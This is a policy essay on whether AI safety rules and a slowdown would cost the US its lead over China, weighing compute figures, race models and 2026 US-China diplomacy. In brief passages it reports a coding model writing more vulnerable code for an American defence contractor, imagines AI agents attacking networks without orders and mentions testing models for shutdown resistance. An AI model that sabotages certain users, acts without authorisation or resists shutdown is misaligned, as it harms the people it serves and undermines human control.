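Intent is even harder to infer from behaviour. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce hackable code when told that the customer was an American defence contractor, and that it systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Someone at Alibaba could have trained the model to sabotage Americans. The model could also have learned hostility towards American contractors from its training text, or reacted to the wording of the request in a way nobody planned. The cause hardly matters to a contractor deciding whether to use the code, but anyone accusing Alibaba of sabotage would need records of how it trained the model. A useful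 first check would be to give an American coding model the same task for a Chinese defence contractor.

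## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Disclosure and testing laws like those that American states have passed would probably slow the leading laboratories by days, too little to give China the lead. If America alone halted AI development for a long time, China could take the lead. Chinese carelessness about safety makes losing the lead more dangerous, but it doesn't make any particular rule more likely to cause that loss. Anyone who opposes a rule because of the race with China therefore needs separate evidence of how much that rule would slow America down.

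### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that a careful country leads in AI and a careless one follows. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If the leader goes slowly and stays ahead, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. If it races, the chance is 6%, because it skips precautions. If it goes slowly and the careless rival overtakes it, the chance is 12%.

Call *p* the chance that the rival overtakes a leader who slows down. The leader then faces these risks:

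- Racing: 6%
- Slowing: 2% × (1 − *p*) + 12% × *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 40%, so slowing is safer as long as the rival's chance of overtaking is below that.

If the rival is more careless, and its figure is 22% instead of 12%, the limit falls to 20%, so the leader can accept only half as much risk of losing its place. Chinese neglect therefore strengthens the race argument, but it doesn't settle it. If a testing rule gave the rival a 5% chance of overtaking, the total risk from slowing would be 2.5% with the first rival and 3% with the more careless one, both well below the 6% risk from racing. If a rival in front were no more dangerous than a racing leader, slowing would be safer unless the rival was certain to overtake.

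In the model, a leader who races can't lose, which overstates the case for racing. If a racing leader has a 10% chance of losing anyway, the limits rise from 40% to 46% and from 20% to 28%, because the choice depends on how much slowing down adds to the rival's chance of winning.

The model also leaves out who holds power afterwards. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory without any accident would be as bad as a 10% chance of catastrophe should add about ten percentage points to the rival's 12%. That lowers the limit to about 20% again, this time because of concern about Chinese power rather than carelessness.

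This model also leaves out any reaction by the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely believed. In that case, the United States would raise China's chance of overtaking it by deciding to race. A careless rival could also cause a catastrophe while in second place, whatever the leader did.

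### Why overtaking is harder than catching up

A follower can copy, but only until it draws level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model around this point. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and must cover the last stretch mostly by itself. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest:

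time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

Here *u* is the follower's copied progress divided by the progress it makes on its own, measured when the leader halts. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is about 4 and a six-month lead lasts about twelve months. If copying supplies half, *u* is 1 and the lead lasts a little over eight months.

The twelve months are an assumption. Gan takes them and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then uses both to calculate how much the follower must be copying. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers copy. Still, the formula suggests that if they copy a good deal, Amodei's limit is stricter than necessary when it holds a slowdown to the length of America's lead.

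A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace when both have equally capable models, so the leader could slow down a lot and still stay ahead. This is largely because the leader has more computing power. With equal computing power, the follower would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve.

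The size of the lead also affects whether each side wants to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theory model in which a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win may choose to pause out of self-interest. When the two sides are nearly level, each fears the other's first move so much that both race, even if both expect the race to end badly.

### What China's own record shows

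"Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," Eric Schmidt said in a remark quoted by *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter from Navigating AI Risks. The same assumption still affected policy in 2026. Trump cancelled the first version of his order on voluntary model testing hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of" the US lead. The version he signed two weeks later cut the testing period from ninety days to thirty.

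Sheehan replied that China had spent four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations and had largely caught up in that time. When its rules on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones and the gap looked likely to widen. Chinese companies then began to produce models that competed with American ones and ran more efficiently, which shouldn't have happened if heavy regulation dooms a country's AI industry.

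China's rules delayed approvals and led some companies to leave the field, and nobody can know how quickly China would have caught up without them. Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation caused the catch-up. He gives much of the credit to researchers, capital and computing power, and to large companies such as Alibaba that had the engineers to build at scale. He also credits Beijing for issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving many details to technical standards that companies helped shape. A less flexible American law could do more harm than China's rules did.

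There are two further reasons not to apply China's experience directly to the United States. First, China's approval system covers services offered to the public and exempts in-house work, so it is weak evidence about the effects of rules that restrict training. Second, China was behind, and a country that is behind can copy some of its progress from the leader. If a rule halved the speed of a country's own research, a follower that copied 80% of its progress would slow by only 10%, while a leader that copied nothing would slow by 50%.

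American companies have since regained some of their advantage, which Sheehan attributes to money and computing power, though an opponent of regulation might credit America's lighter rules. The American lead in the Artificial Analysis ranking also widened sharply between January 2026, when California's frontier law took effect, and December, but that timing doesn't show that the law caused the gain. Similarly, China's catch-up under regulation shows that strict rules and rapid progress can go together, but it doesn't measure how much the rules slowed progress.

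### Compute, the lead and the price of light rules

In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the lead depends mainly on compute, the chips available to train and run AI. He estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years.

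Figures from 2026 broadly support his ratio. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on national AI capacity, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly seven to one. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the leading AI chips at just over 5% and falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total and would raise the share to 7–8%. Huawei is already far behind Nvidia, and by 2028 it may produce only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia if it can't buy foreign memory chips. These figures miss some of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the effective gap is probably smaller.

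The American lead in models is shorter than Alexander's figure of one to two years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. In July, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding. A week later, government testers found it well behind at hacking. By late November the concern was that China would lose ground, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

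Predictions about the lead deserve some caution. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks also argued that the United States could adopt guardrails without losing its lead. The argument rested partly on the claim that chip controls "all but guarantee" that China couldn't train the next generation of systems, but Chinese developers went on to train competitive ones.

Alexander's estimate of what the rules cost has three steps:

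1. Two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, do the kind of testing that the state laws have in mind on what he guesses are budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company.
2. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add a thousandth or less.
3. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for possible later demands, such as outside audits.

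An advantage of ten to one would then shrink to about 9.8 to one.

This is a blogger's rough estimate, and it depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a run cost $2.5 billion and the full burden were $250 million, the rules would add 10%, and the advantage would fall to about nine to one, which is still a large lead. The rules would burden smaller companies more. A company with just over $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, would spend about 5% of its revenue on $25 million of testing.

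Delay could threaten the lead more than expense, because the lead in models is only months long. If companies had to wait six months for permission to train, most of it could disappear. The state laws require no such wait, and even if a launch were delayed, the company could still use its new model in-house to build the next one.

Alexander also thinks some safety rules would help America stay ahead. California's law makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, which could make Chinese espionage harder. Tags that reveal a chip's location would help curb smuggling. He is more worried about laws such as Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. Such laws could slow the adoption of AI, which is the area where he thinks China is most likely to win.

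Chip sales would affect the lead far more than any of these safety laws. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 10 to 30 times as much compute as China if it didn't sell China advanced chips, but only about twice as much if it did. He criticises David Sacks for opposing safety regulation while trying to loosen export controls. Anyone who rejects a testing law because it would lose 2% of the advantage should object much more strongly to chip sales, which would lose most of it.

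### "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and the replies to it

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the race argument on its own terms, asking whether deregulation would deliver the security it promises. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says that the argument works only if three things are true:

- Deregulation produces a lasting lead and not just a burst of speed.
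- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Arriving first adds more to national security than poorly regulated AI takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. The article cites Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes on models' answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had far more compute and private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, open publication and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs. The gap may have stopped narrowing since then, as Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's latest AI Index put it at 2.7%.

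A defender of the race argument could answer that a short lead might be enough. In the scenario behind Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field, and makes half of that progress in the last three months. A rival that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished. Benchmark results from 2024 can't rule this out. This argument holds only if AI greatly accelerates its own development, as Amodei thinks it already does.

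Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries to address whether rules slow developers. Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, and this cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Reforms at the US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to 9.9. These examples show that regulators can become faster, but a ten-month review would last longer than America's average lead in AI. The article also cites a survey in which investors welcomed clear rules. It presents this as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets.

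The article's Chinese example supports both sides. Regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months, which shows that Chinese developers face regulation, but also that an approval system can delay a company long enough to erase a whole lead. Later applicants were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

Abiri concedes that bad rules cause harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Abiri concludes that how a country regulates matters much more than whether it does. This is persuasive, but a narrower race argument could still be made against particular rules that would be slow or badly designed.

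Abiri's third objection is that racing without safeguards creates its own dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control. American rules would reduce the danger from American models, which are the most capable. They don't bind Chinese developers, so some of these dangers would remain, but Chinese neglect is no reason to give up that reduction.

### From testing rules to a pause

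Almost all of this evidence concerns rules that let companies train models at any speed. A pause delays companies directly, so we can't infer its effect on the lead from China's experience with chatbot approvals or from Alexander's 2%. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a rough idea of the difference, using the same 18-month scenario. At full speed, each laboratory uses half its compute for research, so a 2% cost amounts to one percentage point of its total compute.

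| Restraint | Delay in the model | Compared with a lead of four to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point less compute for research | About 3 days | Negligible |
| Half as much compute for research | About 4 months | Half of it or more |
| The pace that three competing laboratories would choose jointly | About 51 months | Many times longer |

The delays overstate the loss somewhat, because a slower leader gives its rival less to copy. They are also illustrations and not forecasts.

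The rules that reduce the American lead least may also improve safety least. In the same model, laboratories racing each other have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project as a pessimistic case. Requiring them all to devote a quarter of their compute to safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers the chance to 54%. Moving at the joint pace lowers it to 4%. The September 2026 White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

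Rules that do slow a leader can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's two-country model, some domestic limits, including a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's systems safer but raise the danger for the world. They slow the leader most near the end of the race, when the careless follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. A limit that spreads the delay over the whole race avoids much of this problem.

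In that model, a halt by the United States alone can still make the world safer. If the leader halts for twelve months but continues its safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. This result relies on the strong assumption that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other side's systems. It also assumes that the follower needs the full twelve months to catch up. If the halt lasts longer than that, the follower takes the lead unless it has halted too.

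## Whether China would match a Western slowdown

No Western government has offered to slow AI development if China does the same, so nobody has directly tested the claim that China would refuse. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing reacted angrily, but mostly to the chip controls in his plan and to his description of China as a danger. It has since agreed to talk with Washington about AI risks, though neither government has promised to slow down.

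### What Beijing rejected in September 2026

Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday, and China's foreign ministry had responded by Monday. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo also called for the open and inclusive development of AI, according to Qi. In the remarks the two articles quote, he neither accepted nor rejected a limit on the speed of development.

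The state press was more specific. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" full of provisions to contain China. Over the following days, it and China Daily argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use the larger American lead to build a global safety regime without China (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*). This reading is hostile but has some basis, because his plan tightens chip controls first and brings China in last. However, he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

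Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that if America wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, Beijing's obvious question would be "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The essay also came at a bad time, a few days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation.

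The best evidence that Beijing objected to the terms comes from the summer before. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government did not respond officially. It reacted only when the same idea came with export controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the Party "will invariably focus on the attack, not the proposal".

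But Chinese officials' silence in July did not mean they agreed. They may have ignored the earlier statements because they expected nothing to come of them, whereas Amodei's essay started an argument in Washington just before a summit. Beijing clearly rejected his terms, but whether it would accept others is unknown.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, much depends on what kind of slowdown the two countries discuss. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, which is their average lag since 2023:

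- If both countries stop training stronger models, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts.
- If both work at half speed, Chinese developers need 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level, and American developers will have moved on by then.
- If both accept the same ceiling on how capable a model may be, American developers stop when they reach it and Chinese developers can keep going until they catch up.

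Of the three options, the ceiling is the one China has the most reason to accept, because China would have to stop only after catching up with the United States. That also makes it the hardest for Washington to accept. Amodei himself wants any slowdown to end before the American lead runs out, unless China slows down too.

### The agreements in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two agreements on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official summaries. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. The Chinese summary lists the same two agreements but calls the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's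 preferred name for AI of any kind, so the American title doesn't mean that the governments agreed to discuss machines smarter than people.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh.

The incident channel could be useful even if both countries develop AI as fast as they can. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese networks without orders, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't launched the attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be closer to frontier safety, but neither country would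 be obliged to use the methods they shared.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua covers this in one sentence and reports nothing about the speed of AI development.

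Trump and Bessent described a fuller agreement. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to a post by jacquesthibs, which gives no details of the guardrails. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's report mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Xi may well have agreed to both, but so far the evidence comes from two American officials.

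Even on the American account, the military agreement does not require either country to slow down. A rule that a person must approve a missile strike restricts how an army uses AI, but it does not stop companies from training stronger models. Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

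Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on this remote access in September. Washington had now adopted one of the parts of his plan that Beijing hated most, while Trump still rejected the slowdown that was supposed to justify it. This gave Chinese officials who suspected that talk of safety was a cover for containment more reason to think so. Yet Xi met Trump that week and called for closer coordination on AI risks, so export controls haven't stopped Beijing from discussing those risks with Washington.

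China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union backed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) calls the declaration the first international agreement on AI safety, and adds that China has also joined government talks on the subject with Washington. But the declaration set no limits on AI development. China's new AI organisation in Shanghai has Russia and Brazil among its founding members but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, so a slowdown would need some other forum.

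### What people in China think of slowing down

Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy specialists. Some sceptics doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown is feasible.

Chinese commentators doubt his motives much as his American critics do. According to Stan, Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that a slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

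"No company will actually slow down," Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the same newspaper, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. This is the claim that China would not reciprocate, with the countries reversed. If each side believes this about the other, neither will offer to slow down, even if the other would have accepted.

The Global Times chose these experts, so their views are better evidence of what the state press wanted to print than of Chinese opinion. But not all of them argued for racing ahead. A day after the newspaper attacked Amodei's "Cold War" plan, it published Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in which experts said that even the winner of an AI race couldn't escape the risks and that cooperation was the only way forward.

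Sheehan and Zhuang report that some influential members of China's AI policy community went further in private, describing growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response. People who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to cooperation, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". But if a few well-placed people are interested, an American offer would have at least some advocates in Beijing.

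The Party's language also became more alarming. On 16 November its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, though the warning would have been the natural place to suggest one if the leadership were preparing to.

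### Whether China is racing towards general AI

Some people doubt that China needs to slow down, because they don't think it is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Thompson recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. American Affairs, a policy journal, says that high-level discussion in China treats AI's potential quite differently from the American idea of a "sprint to AGI". Beijing's AI+ plan, which never mentions AGI, fits this view.

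Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives two reasons why Chinese developers compete on kinds of progress other than AGI: Beijing's priorities and the constraints on the industry. If Beijing doesn't want AGI, it would give up little by limiting the largest training runs. But if Chinese companies hold back because they lack chips, they might race as soon as they got them. In that case, an American offer of more chips in return for a slowdown could remove one of the constraints slowing China down.

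Several leading Chinese developers say openly that they are trying to build very powerful systems. DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called such self-improvement "a very plain idea". These companies seem to jacquesthibs to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond any human. If that impression is right, it could matter a good deal for a slowdown, because managers who expect AI to outgrow human control have a reason to want a pause. Those who expect it to become about as good as a skilled employee will mostly see lost sales.

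DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu described the pressure to race in a personal blog post that went viral in September. Irene Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu specialises in kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run AI models efficiently, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He says he keeps working on AI because other companies' models would end his career anyway, and that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

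We can't infer from one engineer's post what DeepSeek would do, let alone China. But his reasoning fits a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who thinks this way might welcome a halt that bound everyone. He would probably reject one designed in San Francisco, since he also wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to all.

Chinese companies may also want to build AGI without expecting to get there first. At AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* adds that one speaker thought even this might be "highly optimistic". A company with such poor odds might welcome a halt, but it might also see the halt as a way to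 keep it in second place permanently.

The evidence therefore suggests that a group of Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mostly wants AI in factories and offices. The government would decide whether to match a slowdown, and it has stopped large technology companies from doing profitable things before. It would be easier to persuade than a government running its own crash programme, though it might start such a programme if officials came to believe that AGI would determine who leads the world.

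### The American training pauses

American companies slowed down slightly in November 2026, when OpenAI paused some internal training and Anthropic delayed its next training run. At about the same time, MiniMax restricted parts of M4 and DeepSeek published its release policy. These events do not clearly test the claim that China would not reciprocate a Western slowdown. Chinese companies could have been responding to American restraint with restraint of their own, but a pessimist could answer that their measures concerned which models to release, while Zhipu was still talking about a model that trains itself.

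The timing doesn't establish either reading, because events in the same month can have separate causes. Zhipu began its first staged release in August, before Amodei's essay and before either American pause. MiniMax was reacting to the results of its own tests, and DeepSeek may have been writing for European regulators. The American and Chinese companies also all had models that had become very good at hacking, which alone could have made them more careful at about the same time.

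The pauses were also a poor test of what China would do. OpenAI paused only some of its training, and Anthropic's delay was about two months, compared with an average Chinese lag of seven months. Both companies were following their own safety plans and asked nothing of China. If every Chinese laboratory had carried on at full speed, that would have been very weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a government that offered to stop.

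### Signals that would test the claim

A government that means to keep racing can easily sign a statement about human control, so a credible signal has to involve some sacrifice. Binding frontier rules from China would be one such signal, because Chinese companies would lose time and money complying with them. The CAC could require the largest developers to show that a model doesn't resist shutdown before they train a stronger one, or Beijing could put such a duty in its planned AI law. The rules would still be better evidence that China takes safety seriously than that it would slow down, since a company that passed every test could go on as fast as before.

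Limits on training would be a more direct signal if the other side could check them. Large training runs need many chips for a long time, so they are hard to hide in a data centre that inspectors know about. Suppose a treaty capped each run at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's heaviest duties. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach the cap. Inspectors who knew how many chips a site had and how long the chips had been running one job could work out whether a company was near the limit.

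Inspectors would have more trouble with smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and training runs split between several sites. Companies also keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, so negotiators would have to lower the cap on computing from time to time. China and America would have an equal need to check each other's laboratories, so both governments would have to let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable facilities.

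The most useful test would be a conditional offer, in which one government promised to slow down for as long as the other did, with inspections. People often ask instead whether China would slow down if the West went first. The two questions can have different answers, depending on what Beijing wants:

| What Beijing wants most | If the West slows down unconditionally | If the West offers an inspected, mutual slowdown |
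|---|---|---|
| To gain ground while the West waits, though it would rather see both slow down than both race | Keeps going | Accepts |
| To avoid a disaster, even if that means coming second | Slows down | Accepts |
| To escape second place, even if both sides have to race | Keeps going | Refuses |

A government in the first row is in the prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan thinks is real. The no-reciprocity claim would be true of it, but it would still accept a deal. So even if China would exploit a one-sided Western pause, it doesn't follow that a mutual slowdown is impossible. Thompson's third premise, that China won't slow down, rules one out only if Beijing is in the third row.

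We can't tell from the reaction to Amodei's essay which row fits China, because a government in any of the three might have been angry about it. His plan put chip controls first, and he had no authority to make promises for Washington. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get China to agree to a mutual deal. A threat might work on a government in the third row by making the race look less attractive than second place. But it could also make a more willing government suspect another attempt at containment, and China's agreement under threat would be weaker evidence that it was willing to reciprocate.

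Chips could also help persuade China to slow down, though perhaps less than Americans assume. Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to make its own. Beijing might therefore want something else in return, such as a ceiling that lets its developers catch up.

China also hasn't made a conditional offer, though it could have at either summit. That is some evidence that it isn't eager to slow down, but the same is true of the United States. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
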